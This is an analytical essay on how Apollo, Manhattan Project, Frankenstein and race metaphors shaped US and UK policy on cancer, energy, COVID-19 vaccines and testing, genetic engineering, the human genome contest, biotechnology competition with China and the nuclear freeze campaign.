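After Apollo reached the Moon, people with other goals asked for similar programmes. Campaigners wanted a moonshot against cancer, and in 1973 President Nixon invoked both Apollo and the Manhattan Project in a plan to end dependence on foreign oil. American and British officials made the same comparisons during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each case, one can check whether the people in charge copied the structure of the earlier programmes or only the name, and whether that structure suited the new problem.

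### What the two programmes had in common

The Manhattan Project had one definite technical goal, to build a working bomb, and so did Apollo, to land a person on the Moon and bring them back safely. Each had one customer, the federal government, so nobody had to sell the product at a price the public would accept. Each also had a single organisation in charge and put speed ahead of cost.

In 2009 the policy analyst Deborah Stine compared the two programmes with federal energy research in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The costs are in 2008 dollars:

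| Programme | Total cost | Years | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Apollo's 2.2% is lower than NASA's peak of 4.4% because it leaves out the agency's other work.

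The Manhattan Project faced fewer limits on spending than Apollo, whose budget NASA had to defend in public every year. An early estimate put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $148 million for 1942–44, but it had spent $2.2 billion by 1946. In February 1944 congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department a blank cheque, while knowing almost nothing about the project.

Energy research is generally regarded as the least successful of the three, but a lack of money only partly explains this. Its funding averaged $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980, as much as Apollo's, although the economy had grown by then. Stine stresses that, unlike the other two, energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted (a variety of energy sources, commercial success and a cleaner environment), and that private companies and households, not the government, would decide whether to buy the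 results.

### A moonshot for cancer

The National Cancer Act of 1971 is the clearest test of whether these precedents shaped an institution, because campaigners asked for a cancer agency modelled on NASA and Congress had to decide whether to create one. Rettig's *Cancer Crusade* (1977) reconstructs the Act's history from documents, hearings and more than sixty interviews.

The leading campaigner was Mary Lasker, a philanthropist and veteran lobbyist whose husband had died of cancer. Federal funding for medical research had grown more slowly since 1968, and she wanted to restore its earlier pace. She also thought that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, focused too much on basic biology and too little on treating patients. By 1969 she had decided that only a "space program" approach would produce a breakthrough. That year her allies took out a full-page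 newspaper advertisement telling Nixon that he could cure cancer. In it, the cancer specialist Sidney Farber said the country lacked only the will, the money and the "comprehensive planning that went into putting a man on the moon".

In 1970 the Senate appointed a panel of scientists, business leaders and others to propose a cancer programme. Ralph Yarborough, the Texas senator who sponsored the panel, asked it from the start to consider a new agency. He later said he had been thinking of the atomic bomb and NASA. The panel's staff director came from the Atomic Energy Commission, where he had managed a reactor programme. He sent the members an essay by James Webb, the former head of NASA, to show them the advantages of an independent agency.

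In September, when the panel's members discussed removing cancer research from NIH, only five were in favour. Lasker and the panel's chairman, an investor named Benno Schmidt, won over the others within weeks, without consulting the leaders of NIH. In December the panel unanimously recommended an independent National Cancer Authority. It also wanted the budget to rise from $230 million to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. The panel argued in its report that the government had succeeded before by giving large scientific projects to independent agencies.

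In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million for cancer research and for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". The panel had used the same comparison to argue for a new agency, but Nixon didn't ask for one. "We do not believe in an AEC [Atomic Energy Commission] or NASA for cancer," his science adviser told medical schools in February.

Although the comparison to the Moon and the atom worked well in a speech, electoral politics better explains why Nixon took up the issue when he did. Senator Edward Kennedy, whom the White House saw as a possible opponent in 1972, was about to introduce the panel's bill. Prominent Republican businessmen on the panel had also been lobbying the president and his advisers.

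At Senate hearings in March, a senator asked Robert Marston, the director of NIH, whether ten years of spending on the scale of the Moon programme would have conquered cancer. Marston said "absolutely no", because scientists would have put the money in the wrong places. The next day Schmidt replied that the valid comparison was with NASA's organisation, not its science, and that the cancer programme needed the same independence in management, planning and budgeting.

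Schmidt was offering NASA as an organisational model rather than a metaphor. That is a more careful argument, but Marston's objection still partly applies. NASA's independence was useful partly because its engineers knew roughly what they had to build. Cancer researchers had more to lose from separation because they did not know which branch of biology would produce the next advance. Rettig observes that the campaigners could use the space analogy selectively, when it was persuasive.

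The public campaign was more effective than the hearings. In April the advice columnist Ann Landers asked why a country that could put a man on the Moon couldn't cure cancer, and told her readers to write to their senators. By mid-May the Senate had received an estimated 250,000–300,000 letters, and later estimates were close to a million. Republican senators who opposed the bill asked the White House for help. On 11 May Nixon proposed a cancer programme that would stay inside NIH but have its own budget and report directly to him. After further bargaining, the Senate voted 79–1 in July for an agency that was nominally part of NIH but almost entirely independent.

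The letters clearly changed the politics of the bill, but the column might have drawn much the same response without mentioning the Moon. It also said that one in four Americans would develop cancer, which was already the disease they feared most.

### Why the House resisted

Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat who chaired the House health subcommittee, didn't want to break up NIH. Most medical scientists agreed with him. They argued that a discovery about cancer might come from research on viruses, genes or immunity that other parts of NIH funded. They also feared that advocates for other diseases would want their own agencies, and the American Heart Association had already told the Senate that heart disease deserved an equal effort. According to Rettig, Rogers also opposed the breakup because he was new to the chairmanship, resented pressure from a powerful lobby, and didn't want to approve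 a bill that people associated with Kennedy.

Rogers wrote his own bill, which kept the National Cancer Institute inside NIH, and the House passed it 350–5. When the two chambers reconciled their bills, the senators gave up the independent agency almost without argument. Rogers later recalled, in The Cancer Letter's *Cancer History Project book spotlight*, that Kennedy cared more about starting the research than about the mechanism.

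The act that Nixon signed on 23 December 1971 still gave the institute unusual privileges. The president would appoint its director, a three-member panel would report to him on its progress, and the institute would send its budget request directly to him, bypassing NIH and the health department. The Cancer Letter's *NCI’s Independence To Be Challenged By Edwards When Cancer Act Comes Up* (1973) credits this arrangement to Rogers as a compromise. But Time's *The Politics of Cancer* reported that the Senate's version had a similar budget route, and Schmidt had asked for budget independence when he cited NASA as the model. The bypass, which the institute still uses, is the most likely lasting effect of the space precedent on the law.

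The campaigners might have asked for independence even without NASA's example. Farber had long wanted more autonomy for cancer research, and the National Institute of Mental Health had set a closer precedent by leaving NIH in 1967. But NASA was much more famous and successful, and its example probably helped them persuade people who knew little about how the government ran medical research.

In 1970 both chambers of Congress unanimously called for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. The comparison with Apollo better explains this deadline, since no scientific finding pointed to that date. In its report, the panel asked only for success "at the earliest possible time", and Congress dropped the deadline without making it law.

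By 1977, according to Rettig, the government had quadrupled its funding for cancer research. Critics were calling the National Cancer Act a failure within a decade, and cancer was still the second leading cause of death 45 years after it passed, according to *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016), from the Seattle cancer centre Fred Hutch. That ranking is a poor measure of progress, because people who survive heart disease live long enough to get cancer. KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* reports that many cancers have become far less deadly. The age-adjusted American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, though much of that fall is due to the decline in smoking.

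In 2016 President Obama announced a Cancer Moonshot under Vice President Biden. It copied even less of Apollo than the 1971 campaign had tried to copy. Congress provided $1.8 billion over seven years, mostly for research through the existing cancer institute. The aim was to make ten years' progress in five, which is much harder to verify than a Moon landing. Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large cancer centre in New York, repeated the old objection in the centre's *Mission Possible?*. He said NASA already had the physics it needed when it planned Apollo, whereas cancer researchers still don't understand all of the basic science.

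### Project Independence

In October 1973 Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States because it was supporting Israel in a war. On 7 November Nixon announced Project Independence, "in the spirit of Apollo, with the determination of the Manhattan Project". He said the country should be able to meet its energy needs without foreign sources by the end of the decade.

In June 1973, Nixon proposed spending $10 billion over five years on energy research, months before the oil embargo and before he compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. His 1980 deadline for energy self-sufficiency is more likely than the funding to owe something to Apollo. Nothing about oil wells or power stations made 1980 a natural date, but Kennedy had also promised a result by the end of the decade.

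Net imports rose at first, from about 35% of the country's oil in 1973 to about 47% in 1977. By then, President Ford had postponed the target to 1985. Government price controls on American oil also worked against the target, because they encouraged people to use more oil and gave companies less reason to drill.

Congress reorganised energy research under a new agency, which absorbed the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, including facilities that dated from the Manhattan Project, and became part of the Department of Energy two years later. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large fuel plants that companies considered too risky. It closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen and the Reagan administration had withdrawn its support. The Congressional Research Service also lists environmental and administrative problems. The comparison with the Manhattan Project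 shows why the customer matters, since cheaper oil removed much of the reason to make synthetic fuel, while cheaper conventional explosives would not have ended the bomb programme.

The United States became a net exporter of petroleum in 2020, forty years after Nixon's deadline, because private companies had learned to extract oil from shale at a profit. Federal research from the 1970s helped them, but it contributed through many firms and thousands of wells, which is very different from how Apollo worked.

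Politicians were still invoking the Manhattan Project in 2009, when a bill in Congress proposed a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" with seven technical goals, from affordable alternative cars to nuclear fusion. Several of the goals had cost limits. The original project had one goal and no such limits, so the bill shared little with it beyond urgency and government money. When the proposal was offered as an amendment to a climate bill, the House rejected it 256–172.

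### Warp Speed and Operation Moonshot

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, fits the old model much better. Officials reportedly first called it "MP2", for a second Manhattan Project, and President Trump compared it to the original when he announced it in May 2020. Its goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021.

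An Army general, Gustave Perna, ran Operation Warp Speed with Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive. Its budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion within months. The government supported several types of vaccine at once, and it ordered doses and paid for manufacturing before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked. The Manhattan Project had similarly produced both uranium and plutonium because nobody was sure which method would work.

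US regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020. Its makers, Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, had accepted a large advance order from Operation Warp Speed but no money for development. The vaccine also built on years of earlier research. At least one vaccine would therefore probably have existed without the programme, though fewer doses might have been ready.

If the reports about "MP2" are right, the planners had the Manhattan Project in mind early enough for it to affect their design. But they may have used the name only to mean that the job was big and urgent. An emergency is reason enough to order early and try several vaccines at once, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they were copying the Manhattan Project.

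Operation Warp Speed struggled once it depended on states, hospitals and pharmacies to organise the injections and on the public to accept them. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then. By the following spring, there were more doses than people willing to take them.

Britain's Operation Moonshot depended on the public from the beginning. In September 2020 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported on leaked plans for up to 10 million COVID-19 tests a day by early 2021. The estimated cost was as much as £100 billion, not far below the annual budget of the health service in England. Prime Minister Boris Johnson hoped rapid tests would let people without the virus live more normally. The government merged the project into its existing testing programme within weeks, and Britain never came close to 10 million tests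 a day.

Rapid tests soon became available in huge numbers, so the technology was not the main obstacle. But the tests missed many infections, and a positive result prevents new ones only if the person stays at home. In Liverpool, which began testing people without symptoms in November 2020, about a quarter of residents took a rapid test in the first month. The share was lower in poor areas, where many people could not afford to miss work.

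Mass testing still seems to have helped. Zhang and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2022 that the Liverpool scheme reduced hospital admissions by about 25%. But a vaccine dose protects its recipient for months, while testing requires people to cooperate repeatedly, often for the benefit of others. The target also counted tests rather than infections prevented. Like the missile totals of the 1950s, the number of tests was easy to measure but only loosely connected to the purpose.

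### The dispute over missions

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its inner cities. Part of his answer was that the landing was a technical task that threatened few people's interests. With a problem such as poor schooling, people disagree about the goal, and nobody knows a method that reliably works.

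In 2010 Nelson, David Mowery and Ben Martin made a related argument about climate change in *Technology Policy and Global Warming*. They wrote that the Manhattan Project and Apollo developed technology for a single government customer, whereas clean energy has to suit millions of households and companies in many countries, and most of these buyers care about the price. They preferred other American precedents, in agriculture, medicine and computing, where the government had supported many researchers and often helped people adopt the results.

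Their argument fits the energy and COVID-19 cases well. Cancer is slightly different, because patients badly wanted a cure but researchers didn't know enough to develop one. Warp Speed also suggests that governments can do more than the argument implies. Vaccines would normally have had many buyers, but the government made itself the main customer by ordering in advance. It could do the same for some energy technologies, though it can't be the main buyer of cars or heating systems.

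Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, is the best-known defender of the Apollo model. In *Mission Economy* (2021) she accepts that social problems are harder than a Moon landing because they also involve politics, regulation and behaviour. She wants governments to copy Apollo's ambition, tolerance of risk and demanding contracts with business, but not its command structure. She argues that a government should set a clear goal with a deadline and let many groups try different solutions. The European Union has adopted missions of this kind, including one for 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030.

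This answers the objection that a mission needs one agency in control and one chosen technology. But it also gives up much of what made the original programmes unusual, and keeps mainly the goal and the deadline. Project Independence had both, and oil imports still rose. Mazzucato's supporters could fairly reply that price controls undermined Nixon's goal, and that a mission should include policies to change what people buy. But those policies would then be responsible for much of the result, and a government could adopt them without the moonshot metaphor.

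## Competing metaphors in genetic engineering policy

Supporters of big programmes for cancer, energy and vaccines compared them to Apollo or the Manhattan Project, and their opponents had no comparison as famous. In the American debate over genetic engineering in the 1970s, both sides had powerful language. Critics talked of Frankenstein and of organisms escaping from laboratories, while researchers warned that rules would make them lose discoveries, funding and colleagues. Congress considered a dozen or more bills and passed none, but the record suggests that this was due more to lobbying, new evidence and a dispute over local powers than to the researchers' language.

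### From a moratorium to guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy them. Biologists were the first to raise concerns about it. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and one of his students wanted to see whether bacteria would reproduce the virus's genes. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned to object that the bacterium they planned to use lives in the human gut.

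According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". His argument on the telephone had been about tumour viruses and gut bacteria, and Berg put the experiment off. The comparison with the bomb seems to have come afterwards.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer some experiments until they understood the hazards better. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. NIH, under its director Donald Fredrickson, turned the rules into detailed guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, for the safest experiments, to P4, which needed airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside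 the laboratory.

"Escape" was a literal term in this debate. Bacteria can leave a laboratory down a drain or on a sleeve, and the guidelines dealt with that hazard directly. The "Frankenstein" metaphor further implied that scientists could not control what they had made and should not have made it.

The scientists had hoped that Asilomar would calm people, but Time's *Doomsday* describes a burst of scare headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. Kennedy also objected that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private, a complaint that didn't rely on the image of a monster. The guidelines bound only researchers with government grants, so a drug company could ignore them.

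### Frankenstein in Cambridge

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to stop the research. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he said. In July the council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents to study the risks.

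Vellucci might well have attacked the laboratory without the Frankenstein metaphor, because he had reasons to fight Harvard that had nothing to do with DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes years of theatrical quarrels in which the mayor once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. His supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where people had long resented decisions about worksites that ignored their health, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

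The review board included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar who later wrote a history of the debate. The members questioned experts on both sides for months. In January 1977 they reported that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside their task, and they recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions. In February the council overrode Vellucci and passed an ordinance that banned P4 work, made the NIH guidelines compulsory and created a committee to oversee the laboratories. Time called the new standards only slightly stricter than NIH's.

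The Frankenstein metaphor probably helped to draw a crowd, but it suggests a ban, and Cambridge didn't adopt one. The result fits better with another frame that Vellucci and other councillors used. They presented the laboratory as a public health problem, and asked about leaking sewers and crowded streets. Massachusetts towns had broad legal powers over threats to health, so the council could lawfully act on this frame, which pointed towards inspection and permits.

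The researchers' warnings about lost leadership also failed to persuade the board. Its members reported that the danger of losing funds or qualified scientists "was never an issue in the deliberations", which they credited to the board's broad membership. The warnings had some basis. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the ordinance forbade experiments that NIH allowed. Chira reports in *Red Tape and DNA* that a University of California team made a discovery in the spring of 1977 that workers in a Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued without the restrictions.

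Cambridge's rules did not drive the field away in the long run. Biogen, which a Harvard chemist helped to found, chose the city for its American laboratory in 1980 and negotiated a revised ordinance with it. One of the company's executives explained that the battle had already been fought in Cambridge, while the neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in Somerville, which had no rules, after 200 residents came to a meeting about it and the city considered a ban. Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world, and by 2024 ninety of its communities had rules. Scheffler thinks the rules helped by making public reactions easier to predict. That is plausible, but both companies mainly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so they may merely have tolerated the rules.

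By 1982 the alarm had become partly a performance. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that before a hearing on the company's new site in Cambridge, Vellucci told him privately, "I'm going to roast you", then assured him that the city wanted the firm. Vellucci wanted the jobs and taxes. That June a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, very close to what residents had feared in 1976, but the company still got its larger plant.

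### Why the federal bills failed

*Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 bills on recombinant DNA between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978. Scientists disliked Kennedy's bill most. It would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Six of the 11 commissioners would have been non-biologists, Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. The main House bill came from Paul Rogers, who had kept cancer research inside NIH six years earlier.

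The bills stalled for reasons that had little to do with monsters. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for Rogers's subcommittee, wrote a memo early in 1978 explaining the delay. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, he says nobody in the negotiations disputed that the safety standards would be the NIH guidelines. They argued about who would enforce the guidelines and who would have to follow them. He blamed the delay on the many procedural amendments and on scientists who didn't understand administrative law. Zimmerman was defending his own side's bills, but his account of the standards is easy to believe because the interim bill he was promoting applied the guidelines to everybody.

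One partial explanation for the failure is that the research turned out to be safer than people had feared. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and broadly agreed that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic germ. Many scientists then testified that they had exaggerated the danger. This explains why they turned against strict bills, but not fully why Congress passed nothing. Months after Falmouth, Fredrickson was still endorsing Zimmerman's two-year bill, which had civil fines of $5,000 and would have covered private companies. He had always preferred guidelines to laws because they were easier to revise, so his support suggests that he saw a gap worth closing.

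The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), doubts that the evidence settled the matter. She argues that scientists narrowed the question to whether one weakened strain could start an epidemic, then publicised the reassuring answer as if it covered other organisms and other hazards. She treats biomedical research as an industry resisting regulation, much as a chemical company might. Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), gives more weight to how scientists' judgement of the risk changed, but he also shows how they had narrowed the debate to technical hazards. The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because the strain was safer than people had feared and scientists also had an interest in focusing on it.

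The lobbying was well organised. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 appeal, came to regret the moratorium and campaigned against any legislation. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called "Friends of DNA", hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment weakened the part of Rogers's bill that would override local rules, Harvard withdrew its support. Harley Staggers, who chaired the full House committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement.

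But by June 1978, as Chira reported, Harvard wanted a federal law, provided the law would override towns such as Cambridge. This fits poorly with the view that scientists simply defeated regulation. It also counts against fear of falling behind as the driving force, since a university that thought any rule would make it lose the lead would have opposed federal rules too.

The third explanation, a dispute over jurisdiction, arose from the override clause. Kennedy supported the right of local governments to set stricter rules. Congressional aides expected the Senate to reject any bill without some form of override, and Kennedy was reportedly losing interest in his own bill. He and Senator Adlai Stevenson asked the health department to use its existing powers over communicable disease to apply the guidelines to everyone. The department's lawyers advised that this might exceed its authority.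 Congress ended its session without passing a law, and in January 1979 NIH relaxed the guidelines.

These explanations are most convincing together. The override dispute blocked a bill that most of the negotiators wanted in some form, and lobbying made that dispute harder to resolve. The reassuring evidence allowed Congress to drop the matter without seeming reckless. West Germany's experience suggests that such a bill could have failed even without the quarrel in Congress. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that a proposed law on genetic engineering failed there in 1980 after fierce resistance from research organisations. However, German politicians had the reassuring evidence too.

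Spivak and colleagues add that the technology's promise was already visible, citing human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Genentech announced that insulin only in September 1978, too late to explain why the bills stalled in 1977, though scientists had isolated the rat insulin gene by that year.

Alarming language probably had its largest effect early, when it drew journalists and senators to the subject. Everything in the final outcome seems to have other possible explanations. The guidelines were based on laboratory practice, and legislators mostly borrowed the guidelines for their bills. Talk of lost discoveries gave legislators a respectable reason to hesitate, but universities also had an ordinary interest in avoiding two sets of rules. The setback to science was also modest. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir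 that Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by two or three years at most.

### The contest to sequence the human genome

Twenty years later biologists were in an actual race. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort led from the United States and Britain, began in 1990. It aimed to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do it in three years for a few hundred million dollars. Celera planned to sell access to its data and to patent some of the genes.

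The public project changed its plans within months:

| Target | Before Celera | October 1998 plan | March 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough draft | None | End of 2001 | Spring 2000 |
| Finished sequence | 2005 | End of 2003 | End of 2003 |

Within days of the announcement, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, raised its funding for the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, England, to £205 million so the centre could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. In March 1999, NIH gave $81.6 million to three American laboratories to speed up the draft.

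The Human Genome Project kept its final standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters, but added an earlier goal of a draft that would cover about 90% of the genome, with gaps and more errors. This let it publish most of the sequence before Celera could restrict access to it, and leave the slow work of correction until later.

The Human Genome Project committed to producing a draft of the genome only after a competitor appeared. Two of its leading scientists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had proposed a faster and rougher approach at the end of 1994, but their colleagues had not adopted it. Better machines would have brought the dates forward somewhat anyway, and Perkin-Elmer sold its new sequencer to both sides, but technology alone doesn't explain the decision to produce a draft.

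This was literally a race. Two teams wanted the same result, and outsiders could compare their progress. If the public project came second, researchers might have had to pay for data that it meant to give away, so its leaders would have had to respond even if nobody had called it a race. They often played down the word. When President Clinton announced the two drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000, Francis Collins, who led the American side, said he was happy that the only race they were talking about was the human race.

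Even so, the race to sequence the human genome had no single winner, although the metaphor usually implies one. Celera used the public project's data in its own assembly, both teams published in February 2001, and the public project finished its more accurate version in April 2003. Celera's greater speed did not give it lasting control of the genome, largely because the public data were free.

### The biotechnology race with China

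American officials now use race language for biotechnology as a whole. In 2022, Congress used defence legislation to create the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose 11 members included legislators from both parties. Its April 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, has a section headed "The United States Must Win the Biotechnology Race". The commission asked for $15 billion over five years, including more than $1 billion through the Pentagon for projects such as shelf-stable blood and stronger explosives, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

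The commission also warned that without swift action in the next three years the country risked "a setback from which we may never recover", as PharmaVoice quotes it. Parts of the claim that China is catching up can be checked, for example by counting clinical trials or factories, but the claim that a loss could be permanent is much harder to support. The genome contest had a single product and a clear finish, and even there the advantage of being ahead soon faded. Biotechnology has thousands of products and no common finish line, and a drug that a Chinese company discovers can still treat American patients.

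BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* quotes the strategy of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". Congress has done more about China than about innovation. The commission's first successes came before its report, when the defence act of December 2024 included proposals on military biotechnology that it had made that May. Announcing them, the commission (2024) quoted its chairman, Senator Todd Young, as saying that if the United States did not lead in biotechnology, its adversaries would.

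The defence act of December 2025 went further by including a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal purchases from biotechnology companies that the government considers a security concern, and federal contracts that rely on them. The restrictions fit the commission's advice, but members of Congress had proposed such restrictions in January 2024, more than a year before the report. Worry about Chinese access to Americans' genetic data would explain them at least as well as a wish to win a race. Young's bill for a national biotechnology initiative, with a coordinating office under the president, had not become law by the end of 2025, and Congress had not provided the $15 billion.

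Defence acts pass every year, so legislators can use them to pass measures that might fail alone, and describing biotechnology as a contest with China helps such measures qualify. This effect of the language is real but modest, and the language did not protect research budgets. After the commission finished its report, the Trump administration took office and froze billions of dollars in biomedical research funding to leading universities, cut NIH's own laboratories and pushed out about a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. It would have had little reason to do any of this if its main aim had been to win a biotechnology race.

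## The nuclear freeze and Star Wars as opponents' language

In the early 1980s, opponents of President Ronald Reagan's nuclear build-up campaigned for a "nuclear freeze". They kept the image of an arms race and asked both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons. When Reagan proposed a shield against missiles in 1983, his critics named it "Star Wars", after the film. Both phrases became famous, but the superpowers never agreed to a freeze and Congress kept funding the shield. Historians still disagree about whether the freeze movement pushed Reagan towards arms talks.

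### A race that both sides could stop

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence and disarmament researcher, spoke to a meeting of anti-nuclear groups that wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. She told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you," according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In April 1980 her institute and three peace groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

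A runner who stops alone loses the race, so Forsberg wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together. She stressed that they were roughly equal, so neither would fall behind. But the race metaphor still led people to ask who was ahead, and the freeze debate, like the missile gap debate, became partly an argument about that. Reagan thought the Soviet Union was ahead, and in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983) he warned against locking the United States into "a position of inferiority".

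The campaign grew quickly. In June 1982 nearly a million people joined a rally in New York, and campaigners collected more than 2.3 million signatures. That autumn, about a third of the American electorate could vote on a freeze, in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. Wittner reports that it won in nine of the states and all but three of the local votes.

The freeze won November's votes by an average of about 60% to 40% (Jagoda, 1982, *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*). The result was much closer in California, where Reagan had campaigned against the freeze and 52.3% voted for it (UC Law San Francisco, 1982). Only Arizona rejected it, with 45% in favour (Ballotpedia, *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*). The measures were non-binding requests for the government to negotiate.

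In five polls during 1983, an average of 72% supported a freeze and 20% opposed it. The idea may have appealed to people before campaigners reached them. In a *Newsweek* poll from March 1982, 60% favoured a freeze while 43% were unaware of the campaign, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

### What the House passed

In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204–202 to replace a freeze resolution with a version closer to Reagan's policy. Democrats gained seats that November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278–149.

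By then the freeze resolution's supporters had accepted many amendments. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, the amended version left negotiators to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze, and let the United States go on modernising and deploying its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Even under a freeze, the United States could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. Another amendment would have ended any freeze that did not lead to reductions within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

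The resolution was also non-binding, and the Senate rejected a similar one. Later that May, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Members could therefore vote for a freeze and still fund a weapon that a real one would have stopped. Maar argues that politicians used the idea to win elections and then compromised on it. The demand was simple enough for a ballot paper, but its supporters in Congress had to settle which weapons it covered and when it would start, and they made concessions on both.

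### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's defence plans. In 1982 Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, led a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies and told them to speak against the freeze around the country. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the freeze movement, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated it.

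Some of Reagan's staff wanted to borrow the movement's words instead. In a memo that Maar found at Reagan's presidential library, James Cicconi, an aide to the White House chief of staff, argued that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language". On 17 April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you."

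Wittner thinks political pressure changed first what Reagan said and then what he did. He cites Reagan's remark to George Shultz, the secretary of state, in the autumn of 1983 that if "arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also credits the movement, but mainly with helping to bring the administration to the talks on long-range weapons that opened in June 1982.

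Other historians, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, emphasize Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Stimmer's *Star Wars or Strategic Defense Initiative* quotes Reagan's press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater, who recalled that Reagan saw freeze protesters outside the White House and said, "Freeze them? I wanna get rid of them."

A third explanation is change in the Soviet Union. The superpowers agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles in 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. By then the freeze movement had faded, and Reagan had easily beaten a Democrat whose party platform endorsed a freeze. Wittner replies that Western peace campaigners had influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" drew on the demands of antiwar organisations, but a weak economy also gave him good reason to spend less on weapons.

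The case that the movement influenced Reagan is strongest for his language in 1982. His lifelong dislike of nuclear weapons can't explain why he began to reassure protesters that April, and Cicconi's memo shows that Reagan's staff were discussing how to reassure them. The case is weaker for the arms talks, because European opinion also mattered. Wittner himself recounts on History News Network that Reagan committed to negotiating over missiles in Europe in May 1981, after pressure from West Germany and before the American campaign had become a national force. The case is weakest for the treaties, because they cut weapons instead of freezing them and depended on Gorbachev.

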